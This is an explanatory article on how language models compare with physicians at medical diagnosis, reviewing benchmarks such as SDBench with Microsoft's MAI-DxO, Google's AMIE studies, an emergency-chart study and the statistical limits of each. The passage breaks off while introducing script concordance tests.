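# Will language models match physicians at diagnosis, and how should physicians oversee them?

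## How diagnosis works and how models came to be compared with physicians

Diagnosis means finding out which disease or injury explains a person's symptoms. Physicians have long had computer programs to help with parts of this work, but most only read one kind of scan or warn of one condition. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, anyone can describe any complaint in ordinary words and get back a list of possible causes. Researchers have compared these lists with physicians' own on thousands of cases. On many written tests, the models now equal or beat physicians. Their performance with live patients is less well measured, and nobody has settled how much of their output a physician should check.

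### From a symptom to a working diagnosis

In an invented but ordinary case, a man of 54 comes to an emergency department with chest pain that began two hours ago. The physician starts with the history, asking what the pain feels like, what makes it worse and what else has happened lately. The pain is sharp and gets worse when he breathes in. He is a little short of breath. He flew home from another continent four days earlier, which he mentions only because the physician asks about travel. On examination his pulse is 108, his blood pressure is normal and the same in both arms, his lungs sound clear, and his left calf is swollen.

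The physician now has a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings: a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung's arteries), a tear in the wall of the aorta, a collapsed lung, pneumonia and a strained muscle. The ranking depends on how dangerous each condition would be to miss as well as how likely it is. A heart attack is less likely here than a strained muscle, a common cause of chest pain, because heart attack pain more often feels like pressure than a stab. But missing a heart attack could kill the patient, while a strained muscle can wait until tomorrow. The physician therefore starts with an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, which shows only a fast rhythm. A blood test then finds slightly raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. This is consistent with either a small heart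 attack or a clot that is straining the heart.

What to order next depends on the pretest probability, the chance of a disease before the test result is in. There is a cheap blood test for clots, the D-dimer. Suppose it is positive in 95 percent of people who have an embolism and negative in 40 percent of people who do not. For a pretest probability p, the chance that a patient with a negative result has an embolism anyway is

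0.05p / (0.05p + 0.40(1 − p)).

If the physician had put p at 10 percent, a negative D-dimer would lower it to about 1.4 percent, low enough to rule out a clot. Given the flight, the fast pulse and the swollen calf, p is closer to 50 percent, and a negative result would only lower it to 11 percent, which is too high to send the man home. The physician therefore skips the D-dimer and orders a CT scan of the lung arteries, which shows the clot.

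Pulmonary embolism is now the working diagnosis, an explanation good enough to act on, and treatment with a blood thinner begins. The diagnosis could still change. A steep rise in a second troponin test would bring the heart attack back into consideration, and someone still has to ask whether the flight or an undiscovered cancer explains the clot.

A test of diagnostic accuracy would normally score only the final diagnosis, but most of the work here was asking about travel, looking at the calf, doing the electrocardiogram first and knowing which blood test was useless. Anyone given a paragraph that already included the flight, the pulse and the calf would find the diagnosis fairly easy. Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi (2025) raise this objection to reports of near-perfect scores in *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* They argue that the models still depended on someone else to supply the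 relevant history and examination findings, and that diagnosis is iterative, with each new result changing what comes next. The article is an opinion piece, and some of its doubts concern models that developers have since replaced. But this objection is to the tests, so better models do not resolve it.

### Language models, reasoning models and retrieval

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, whenever a prediction is wrong. Further training on sample answers and human ratings teaches the model to answer questions usefully. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as "large" when it has more than a billion parameters.

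Because this procedure does not check individual facts, models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, including references to articles that do not exist. Takahashi and colleagues add a weakness specific to diagnosis. A model may give too little weight to how common a disease is, and so rank a rare condition that closely matches the symptoms above a common one that partly matches them. In the notation of the chest-pain case, the model has a poor estimate of p.

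Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained further, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to write out intermediate steps before answering. In a diagnostic case, the model can use these steps to compare each candidate diagnosis with the findings and rule some out. Retrieval is a separate addition in which software searches a collection of sources, such as clinical guidelines and journal articles, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The answer can then draw on material newer than the model's training, and a reader can follow the citations. However, retrieval can't supply facts missing from the description of the patient, such as a recent flight.

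### Turning a diagnosis into a score

Most comparisons use vignettes, written patient cases in which someone has already selected the facts that matter. Of the 30 studies that Shan and colleagues reviewed, 13 used cases from the records of real visits, 10 used published case reports and 5 used cases that researchers wrote for the purpose. The rest mixed these sources or left the source unclear. None of the 30 studies had a model diagnose a patient in real time.

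The best-known published cases are the case conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* has printed for about a century. A physician who does not know the answer reasons through a case in front of colleagues and commits to a diagnosis, and then the pathologist or a decisive test result reveals what the patient had. The format is well suited to comparing physicians with machines because each case includes a physician's attempt and a firm answer. But the hospital picks these cases because they are hard and instructive. A high score on them shows skill at hard cases but is only weak evidence of skill in routine clinic work, where most of the difficulty is in noticing the rare patient whose case is not routine.

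Another drawback of published cases is that they may appear, with their answers, in a model's training data. Takahashi and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did significantly worse on unpublished vignettes than on published internal medicine cases.

Every score also needs a reference diagnosis, the answer that counts as right. Shan and colleagues found three kinds: the final diagnosis in the patient's record or the case report, an answer the case's writer fixed in advance, and the judgement of experienced specialists. All of them can be wrong. For example, a hospital record contains the diagnosis physicians settled on, so if they were wrong, a model that gave the correct diagnosis would be marked wrong.

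Accuracy also depends on how many guesses are allowed. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis on the list is correct, and top-10 accuracy is the share in which the correct diagnosis appears anywhere in the first ten. If a model lists the right disease first in 45 of 100 cases and somewhere in its first ten in 80, the same answers give a top-1 accuracy of 45 percent and a top-10 accuracy of 80 percent. Top-10 accuracy matters more to a physician who wants to know what she may have overlooked, while top-1 accuracy matters more to a frightened person at home who may read only the first line. A study that allowed the model ten guesses and the physicians one would not show which is better at diagnosis.

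### Clinicians and patients as users

Models are used for diagnosis in two ways, and study results from one do not carry over to the other. In the first, a clinician consults the model about a patient, supplies the examination findings and test results, and can reject the answer. In the second, the patient consults the model directly, decides what to type, usually has no examination findings, and may act on the reply without anyone checking it.

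Most US physicians now report using AI in their practice, but far fewer report using it to assist with diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 72 percent reported at least one use, up from 48 percent in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81 percent also includes physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39 percent, three times the 2024 share. Only 17 percent reported using AI to assist with diagnosis.

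Other estimates are higher. More than 65 percent of physicians use AI daily or weekly for clinical or administrative work, according to a report by the physicians' network Doximity, described by Hughes (2026) in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*. OpenEvidence, a free chatbot for clinicians that carries advertising, reached about 65 percent of US doctors and almost 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026 alone. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* took this figure from NBC News, which attributes it to the company in a passage quoted by beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, so it deserves some caution. By November, Vaidya (2026) had reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* on a new survey that found use had surged during the year and many physicians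 were using AI to make clinical decisions.

The gap between 17 percent and 65 percent is probably smaller than it looks. A physician who asks a chatbot what can raise troponin slightly in a man with sharp chest pain is both looking up the literature and working on a diagnosis, but on a survey she has to choose one answer. Physicians also ask about fields other than their own. Newsroom America's *Study: 556,200 Doctors Now Using AI* (2026) relays a *Harvard Gazette* report that many of the doctors in a very large study asked about matters outside their expertise, where a wrong answer is hardest to spot.

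KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in a May survey that 29 percent of US adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent in June 2024. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from a month later, which found that 34 percent of adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15 percent to help decide whether to see a doctor. The last group deserves the most attention, because a falsely reassuring answer can mean that no physician sees the case.

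Among these users, 47 percent call the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5 percent find it of little or no help. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since a person wrongly told that their pain is muscular will also feel helped, at least for a while. Physicians hear about little of this use. In the American Medical Association survey, 30 percent believed that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8 percent said that most of their patients told them so. About 40 percent of the physicians would sometimes or definitely want patients to use AI to interpret new symptoms before a visit, while 35 percent would rarely or never want it.

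### The first measurements

Studies comparing general-purpose chatbots with physicians became common in 2023, and by 2025 there were enough to pool. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) was the largest early synthesis. It included 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024. GPT-4 appeared in 54 of them and its predecessor GPT-3.5 in 40, so almost all the models evaluated predate reasoning models.

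The models' pooled accuracy was 52.1 percent. Physicians as a whole were 9.9 percentage points more accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.3 points behind the models to 22.0 points ahead. That interval includes zero, so the difference was not statistically significant, but the result does not show that the two were equal, since a physician lead of 20 points also fits the data. Trainees and residents were a negligible 0.6 points more accurate than the models. Physicians beyond that stage, whom the review calls experts, were 15.8 points more accurate, with an interval of 4.4 to 27.1, which excludes zero.

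Only 17 of the 83 studies tested physicians, so much of the models' average comes from cases that no physician in the pool attempted. The statistical model adjusted for specialty and type of task, which helps, but it cannot adjust for how hard each case was. Takita and colleagues rated 76 percent of the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of small sets of cases and undisclosed training data, although restricting the analysis to the sounder studies changed the result little. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* points out that most of the studies also did not report their prompts in any standard way. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the spread in results came from poorly worded prompts.

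In the smaller review by Shan and colleagues, which included only studies that compared models with clinicians, the best model's accuracy for the primary diagnosis ranged from 25 percent to 97.8 percent across studies. Clinicians were more accurate than the models in 20 of the 30 studies. An average of such varied results reflects the mix of tests at least as much as the models' ability.

The experts' 15.8-point lead also obscures a trend toward better performance in newer models. In the 83-study pool, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were significantly worse than expert physicians, but the analysis found no significant difference between experts and several newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Each of those newer models appeared in only a handful of studies, so this result alone was weak evidence that models were catching up. Later models have since outperformed the pooled results, so the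 15.8-point lead shows how experts compared with the models of 2023 and early 2024.

Three questions remain. Do physicians still outperform models at any part of the work, from taking the history to revising the diagnosis, and if so, will models catch up? Who should check the answers patients get directly from a model? And how should physicians oversee a model if they are no longer reliably more accurate than it is?

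## What the diagnostic gap is, and where models now lead

The diagnostic gap is a model's accuracy minus the accuracy of a stated group of physicians on the same task, with the same information and the same scoring:

gap = A(model) − A(physicians).

A positive gap means the model leads. In the pooled studies of 2018 to 2024, the gap against expert physicians was −15.8 percentage points. Most of the larger comparisons since then found a positive gap, in one case of more than 60 points.

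The diagnostic gap is the difference between a model's score and physicians' scores, and nearly all the difficulty in measuring it is in choosing which scores to compare. We can't say how far ahead of doctors GPT-5 is without specifying the task, the information each side can get, which physicians take part, what they may look up and what counts as a right answer. Changing just one of these can move the gap by more than ten points, even on the same cases. For example, Microsoft has published two sets of results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and changed the rules for physicians in between.

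### A test in which someone has to ask

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, share Takahashi and colleagues' objection to vignettes. Their benchmark, SDBench, turns 304 consecutive case conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into step-by-step encounters. Each begins with two or three sentences. One opening describes only a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital with fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on his chest images and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood. The physician or model can then ask about the history and examination, order a test by name, or give a single final diagnosis.

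A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case, including the diagnosis. It releases a finding only in reply to a request that would produce that finding in a real hospital. For example, it gives the numbers for a complete blood count when that test is requested by name, but not in reply to a vague request for "blood work." It does not interpret results or offer hints. If the man with chest pain from the previous section were a case in SDBench, the gatekeeper would reveal his flight only in reply to a question about travel.

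No published case contains the result of every test that someone might order. In early trials the gatekeeper answered such requests with "Not Available", which showed the person or model asking that they had departed from the real physicians' approach. Nori and colleagues therefore changed it to invent a result that fits the rest of the case and present it like any other. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis. But invented results agree with the case by design, whereas real tests also produce false positives, so extra testing is probably more informative in SDBench than on a ward.

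Another model acts as judge and scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the answer would leave the patient's management largely unchanged. An answer that names the right disease but leaves out a minor qualifier earns a 4, while one that names the right general category but the wrong cause earns a 3 and fails. The judge was OpenAI's o3, which was also the main model under test, so its scores could be biased towards its own answers. Microsoft's physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the judge on five, four of which they thought it had scored too low.

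SDBench also tracks the cost of each diagnosis. Each visit costs $300, however many questions it includes, and ordering a test ends the visit. Software converts each test into a standard billing code and looks up its price in a large US health system's 2023 price list. The totals are rough, but they keep a model from appearing skilled just because it ordered every test.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that has an ordinary language model play five physicians in turn. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it after every finding. Another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that would disprove it, a fourth objects to expensive tests that add little, and a fifth checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then asks a question,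 orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel considered poisons available inside a hospital in its first round, asked about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test and spent $795. Microsoft chose this example, so it illustrates how the panel is meant to work but is little evidence of how often it helps.

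### From four times as accurate to more than twice

In the 2025 preprint, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain used the same interface as the models. They had a median of 12 years' experience; 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the original cases are on the internet. The physicians got 19.9 percent of the cases right, and the best of them got 41 percent. MAI-DxO running on o3 got 79.9 percent with a spending limit, and 85.5 percent when several panels worked in parallel and another panel chose among their answers. The claim that the system was four times as accurate as physicians came from this comparison.

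When *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026, the claimed advantage over physicians was smaller than before because the comparison was now with physicians who could use reference materials, not because the system had got worse. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, a Reuters report, describes the system as "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians using textbooks and the internet. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives the scores as 83 percent against 36 percent. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) reports that physicians without reference materials scored about 22 percent.

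The table below sets out the gaps that follow from these figures. All but the last row use the *New England Journal* cases.

| Report | Model or system | Physicians | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues | GPT-4o alone, 49.3% | No aids, 19.9% | +29 |
| Nori and colleagues | o3 alone, 78.6% | No aids, 19.9% | +59 |
| Nori and colleagues | MAI-DxO on o3, spending limit, 79.9% | No aids, 19.9% | +60 |
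| Nori and colleagues | MAI-DxO on o3, several panels, 85.5% | No aids, 19.9% | +66 |
| 凤凰网 | MAI-DxO on GPT-5, 83% | No aids, 22% | +61 |
| 凤凰网 | MAI-DxO on GPT-5, 83% | Reference materials, 36% | +47 |
| 凤凰网 | MAI-DxO, 325 emergency cases, 80% | 47% | +33 |

With physicians working from memory, the gap was about 60 points in both 2025 and 2026, even though Microsoft had moved from o3 to GPT-5. Letting physicians use reference materials narrowed the gap by 14 points. The ratio of the scores fell from 3.8 (83 to 22) to 2.3 (83 to 36), so the reference materials account for essentially the whole change from "four times" to "more than twice". If the two groups had different physicians or different cases, part of the 14 points would come from that instead.

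The aided figure is the better one to quote, since a physician facing a baffling patient would look things up. The ban on doing so was originally meant to keep physicians from finding the published answers. Finding them would have raised physicians' scores, so it can't explain why 36 percent is so low.

Forty-seven points is still a very large gap, but much of it probably reflects the choice of physicians. A primary care physician with one of these cases would make a first guess and refer the patient to a specialist, but SDBench did not allow referrals. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. Nobody has compared it with a team. The 2025 physicians also spent an average of only 11.8 minutes on a case and were told to complete as many as they could, while a teaching hospital had spent days or weeks on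 each one.

The emergency cases in the last row are closer to ordinary hospital work. KSL says they come from a major database of emergency room admissions. Physicians did better on them and the system did slightly worse, so the gap fell to 33 points. It would probably be smaller still on everyday complaints, but SDBench has none. All 304 of its patients had conditions worth publishing, so the benchmark can't measure how often the system would give a false positive, such as diagnosing a rare disease in someone with a cold.

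For the strongest models in the table, a plain chatbot with a short prompt accounts for more than nine-tenths of the lead over unaided physicians. The single panel without a spending limit raised accuracy from 78.6 to 81.9 percent on o3, which was not a statistically significant gain, and from 78.9 to 83.2 percent on GPT-5. Weaker models gained more, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points. For a strong model, the panel's main benefit is lower cost, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735 a case on o3 and from $8,409 to $5,430 on GPT-5.

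Whether MAI-DxO costs less than physicians also depends on its configuration. Reuters reports the researchers' finding that work-ups cost less when the system designs them. But according to figures in 凤凰网, physicians with reference materials spent $4,725 a case, less than the system's unrestricted panel. The system cost less than the physicians only when it had a spending limit, at $2,241 a case with 80.9 percent accuracy. That is a very good trade, and the version with the spending limit is the one that deserves attention.

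### Consultations with actors

SDBench tests the choice of questions but not the ability to talk with a patient. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language and doesn't ramble or forget when the pain started, as a patient might. Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) was tested in conversation with people. Its main tests copy a medical school examination format in which trained actors play patients from a script and examiners score the consultation.

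In the first large comparison, published by Tu and colleagues in 2025, actors held text conversations with AMIE, a language model, and with 20 primary care physicians across 159 scenarios, without knowing which they were talking to. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialist physicians rated its consultations higher on 30 of 32 scales, some of which covered manner, including empathy. However, the text format put the physicians at a disadvantage, because few physicians are used to taking a history by typing to a stranger, which is how a language model normally works.

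A later study tested the management of disease over several visits instead of diagnosis. It compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios, and raters judged the plan after the first visit appropriate in 95 percent of AMIE's cases and 72 percent of the physicians'. That 23-point gap is well beyond what chance would explain on 100 cases, which is about 10 points either way. It is less clear what the gap measures, because the researchers built the scenarios around published treatment guidelines. Plans that followed the guidelines closely were likely to do well, and following them closely is easier for a language model than for a physician with a full clinic. Following guidelines is most of what good management requires for common conditions, but it does not show how well a model or physician would treat a patient whose other illnesses rule out the recommended drug, or who will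 not take it.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the studies with patient actors as showing that AMIE is comparable to primary care physicians and in some respects superior. It also notes that actors don't reproduce real patients' anxiety, differing ability to use the technology, unpredictable symptoms or unusual ways of describing them. Actors work from a script based on a diagnosis, whereas many real patients have a vague complaint and more than one thing wrong, and some book an appointment for one problem when they want to talk about another.

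### Hospital records, simulated and real

Tests based on hospital records use facts from actual care but leave out the conversation with the patient. In a simulated hospital record, a system called MIRA scored 87.8 percent on 311 cases, against 78.1 percent for physicians. This 9.7-point lead is much smaller than MAI-DxO's 47 points, mostly because the physicians scored higher here. On the *New England Journal* cases, physicians got only about one in three right, even with reference materials, which left far more room for a model to lead than the 22 points available here. If the physicians attempted all 311 cases, sampling error would be about 6 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation for MIRA's lead. The lead may be larger or smaller at other hospitals or with a different mix of patients.

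The best-known comparison on real records is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in April 2026. According to the market research company M3 Global Research, the researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview on classic training cases and on the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, without rewriting the charts. The clinical reference service epocrates reports that at triage, when a newly arrived patient's chart holds little information, the model gave the correct or a very close diagnosis in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 50.0 to 55.3 percent for physicians. It also reports that the gap was widest when the least information was available.

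That last finding contradicts the common expectation that a model needs a full file and that an experienced physician can do more with little information. The reason may be that a short chart entry leaves dozens of diagnoses open, which favors a model trained on text about all of them. As the test results come in, the answer becomes obvious to everybody and the scores converge. But the physicians in the study also had only the chart. A physician at a real triage desk can see whether the patient is grey and sweating, which early on may be more informative than anything in the record.

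### How sure is a lead of 11.8 points?

Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported the result as 67 percent for the model and 55 percent for physicians. The model's 67.1 percent is 51 of 76 cases, and the better-scoring physicians' 55.3 percent is 42, so the model led by nine patients.

Suppose first that the model and the physicians had seen two separate groups of 76 patients. The standard error of the difference would be

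√(0.671 × 0.329 / 76 + 0.553 × 0.447 / 76) = 0.078,

or 7.8 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is about 15 points. The gap would then lie anywhere from 4 points in the physicians' favour to 27 points in the model's. An interval that includes zero would not support the headline.

But they diagnosed the same patients, and the calculation above throws that away. Some charts are easy and both sides get them right. Others are hopeless and both get them wrong. Neither sort helps to show who is better, although both add to the apparent noise when one treats the groups as separate. All the information is in the charts where one side was right and the other wrong. Let b be the number that only the model got right and c the number that only the physicians got right. The difference b − c has to be 9, since 51 − 42 = 9. The standard error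 for n patients is now

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which shrinks as the two sides agree more often.

The usual paired test, McNemar's, treats each of the b + c disputed charts as a coin toss and asks how often fair coins would split at least as unevenly as b to c. Two invented splits show how much depends on this:

- If the model alone was right on 12 charts and the physicians alone on 3, the test gives p = 0.035, and the confidence interval runs from about 2 to 21 points. The lead is statistically significant.
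- If the split was 19 to 10, the lead is still nine patients, but p = 0.14 and the interval runs from about −2 to 25 points. The lead could easily be luck.

The model's lead of nine patients is significant at the usual 5 percent level if there are 17 or fewer disputed charts, but not if there are 19 or more. (The number has to be odd for the difference to be nine.) If the two sides' successes were unrelated, we would expect about 37 disputed charts. Diagnosticians tend to find the same charts hard, so the real number is probably lower, but we can't tell from the two percentages whether it is as low as 17. Against the lower physician score of 50.0 percent, the model leads by 13 patients, or 17 points, and the interval excludes zero even with the cruder method.

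Both calculations also leave out the uncertainty about the physicians. They estimate how the result might change with another 76 patients but the same people reading the charts. Physicians vary a lot. In SDBench, they averaged 20 percent, and the best scored 41 percent. When a comparison includes only a few physicians, choosing different ones could move the gap by several points, and adding patients would not reduce that uncertainty. A sensible conclusion from this study is that a model from 2024 was at least as good as the physicians it faced at early emergency diagnosis from the chart, and probably better.

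### Real patients at a Boston clinic

Between April and November 2025, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested AMIE with patients who were ill at the time, which none of the comparisons so far had done. The study took place at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in *The Lancet* on 8 October 2026.

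Adults with an urgent appointment for a single complaint chatted with AMIE by text from home, up to five days before the visit. AMIE took the history, asked follow-up questions based on the diagnoses it was considering, summarised the history for the patient to correct, and then named possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. One hundred patients finished the conversation, and 98 of them attended the visit.

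Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart, including later test results and specialists' notes, and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or one very close to it, first in 55 of the 98 cases (56 percent), among its first three in 73 (75 percent by the paper's count), and among its first seven in 88 (90 percent, the headline figure).

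The comparison with physicians relied instead on panels of three internists, who rated AMIE's list of diagnoses and the clinician's for each patient without knowing which was which. The lists did not differ significantly in quality (p = 0.6). The management plans did not differ significantly in appropriateness or safety, although the clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The blinding seems to have worked reasonably well, since the raters guessed the author correctly 59 percent of the time, with a confidence interval that just includes the 50 percent expected by chance.

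The study does not meet the definition of the diagnostic gap because the two sides had different information, so its result can't be recorded as a gap of zero with real patients. AMIE had only what the patient typed, while the clinicians could question the patient themselves, in many cases examine them, and consult the record. Most of the clinicians also had AMIE's list. Of the 60 who returned a survey about a visit, 44 had read the transcript or summary beforehand. So the raters were largely comparing the model alone with physicians who had already consulted it, and the study had no arm with physicians alone.

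A related problem with the accuracy figures is that no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. Many of these complaints went away on their own, and the "final diagnosis" was what the clinician had presumed at the visit, quite possibly after reading AMIE's suggestions. If those suggestions influenced the clinician's diagnosis, AMIE would be more likely to match it. AMIE's accuracy did tend to be higher in this group than among the 46 patients with a confirming test, which is consistent with such influence, but presumptive diagnoses are also likely to be the simpler ones. Brodeur and colleagues themselves call presumptive diagnoses a weaker standard.

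AMIE produces longer lists of possible diagnoses than clinicians write down, so the researchers cut both lists to the same length to hide which was which. This removed any advantage AMIE's breadth gave it. But the clinicians' lists came from their chart notes, and a busy clinician doesn't write down every possibility she considered and dismissed. It is hard to say whether the shortened lists hurt AMIE more than the incomplete notes hurt the clinicians.

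The study does show that the system can take a usable history from people who are unwell. Clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful in preparing for 33 of 44 visits. The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds agreed in advance. By the preprint's count, they spoke up in three cases: once to rule out an emergency, once to make clear when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number of conversations that the physicians corrected or added to as high as six, and notes that Google's parent company paid for the study. But with only 100 conversations, zero stops is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100, which would be far too high for a service with millions of users.

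### Text, selected cases and older models

These comparisons share some limits, which do not all favour the same side. First, the models worked from text. In SDBench, even scans are given as written descriptions, so someone has already interpreted them. In the emergency study, the chart held only what a nurse or physician had noticed and thought worth recording. Working from text removes the physician's advantage of seeing and touching the patient, and hides the model's dependence on other people's observations. Models are starting to work from more than text. Palepu (2026), in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, reports on AMIE in live video consultations, though these were also simulated.

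Selection also affects every study, including the one with real patients. The Boston clinic's staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere. Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients with known pregnancies, mental health complaints or records that did not list English as their main language, and required a laptop or desktop computer. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 100 patients completed a conversation. People over 60 made over half of all the visits, but about half of the participants were under 50. The supervisors said AMIE took longer with older patients who had long medication lists, and a new symptom has the most possible causes in these patients. An accuracy of 56 or 90 percent among the participants may not hold for them.

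However, by the time a journal prints a comparison, the model is a generation or more out of date, while the physicians are about as good as they were. On the tasks tested here, the published gaps therefore more likely understate the models' current lead than overstate it. The emergency study used o1-preview, the first MAI-DxO results used o3, and the second used GPT-5. AMIE's clinic version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and then on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the larger model had become too slow on the study's equipment. OpenAI and Google have since replaced all of these models.

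Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan to have patients in the emergency department's waiting room talk directly to MAI-DxO. They will compare its judgement of who needs care first with that of physicians who have not read its answer. This would avoid the main flaw in the AMIE comparison, where the physicians had read the system's answer. As of late October 2026, the partners had published no results.

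## Where models still do worse than physicians

Most studies that document weaknesses in diagnostic models never tested physicians on the same task, so they don't show that models do worse than physicians. When physicians took the same test, the best models did better at working up chest pain and at advising on cases that generalists had referred to specialists. Physicians did better at judging how much a new finding should change a diagnosis, although other physicians had supplied the answer key. Physicians can also examine the patient, which a model working from text cannot do.

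### Keeping several diagnoses open

At the start of a case, a physician draws up a differential diagnosis, a list that should include every diagnosis worth testing for and no others. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on this task with 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and answered select-all-that-apply questions about which diagnoses to consider, which tests to order, what the final diagnosis was and how to manage it. They got the final diagnosis right more than 90 percent of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital system's announcement of the study. But they often failed more than 80 percent of the questions on the differential diagnosis.

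The study counts any answer that is not perfect as a failure. Suppose a differential question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80 percent of the time, independently. It gets all eight right only 17 percent of the time (0.8⁸), so it fails 83 percent of such questions. A final diagnosis normally names one disease, which leaves far fewer chances for error. In the study's regression on average accuracy, models scored about 21 points lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than the failure rate suggests.

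The study's summary score, PrIME-LLM, plots accuracy in five areas (the four above and a miscellaneous group) as the corners of a five-sided chart. It then divides the area inside by the area for perfect marks. With accuracies r₁ to r₅, this works out as

PrIME-LLM = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5.

A model with the same accuracy r in every area scores r², so 88 percent accuracy in each gives 0.77. Rao and colleagues favour the score partly because it ranges from 0.64 to 0.78 across the models, while overall accuracy ranges only from 0.81 to 0.90. Squaring accounts for most of the wider spread, since 0.81² is 0.66 and 0.90² is 0.81. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Because the formula multiplies the accuracies of neighbouring areas, listing the five areas in a different order could change a model's score, which makes no clinical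 sense.

No physicians answered these questions. Rao and colleagues write that clinicians preserve uncertainty while models settle too early on one answer, but they acknowledge that they did not design the study to compare the two. Physicians might fail most of these questions too if one missing or extra diagnosis counted as failure.

The emergency department study in *Science* found that the model's lead over physicians was widest when information was scarcest, which seems to contradict this result. epocrates concluded from the study that a model's second opinion may be especially useful early in care. Both findings can be true, because models and physicians both do worse at the start of a case than at the end, and the difference may be larger for physicians. The studies also scored answers differently. A physician writing as allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language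 Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that rubrics which reward long lists favour models most when there is little information to narrow the list. Rao and colleagues' scoring has the opposite effect, because a single wrong extra diagnosis makes the whole answer count as wrong. A useful test would apply a small penalty for each unnecessary suggestion and a large one for missing a dangerous disease.

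Rao and colleagues also tested the models without web search or optional reasoning settings. They describe the results as baseline performance. A physician or patient using the same products with those features on could get better answers.

### Revising a judgement when a new finding arrives

A script concordance test measures how far a new finding should move a clinician's opinion. Each question gives a short case, a diagnosis to consider and a new finding. The test-taker rates how the finding changes the diagnosis on a scale from −2 (very unlikely) to +2 (very likely), with 0 for no effect (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*).

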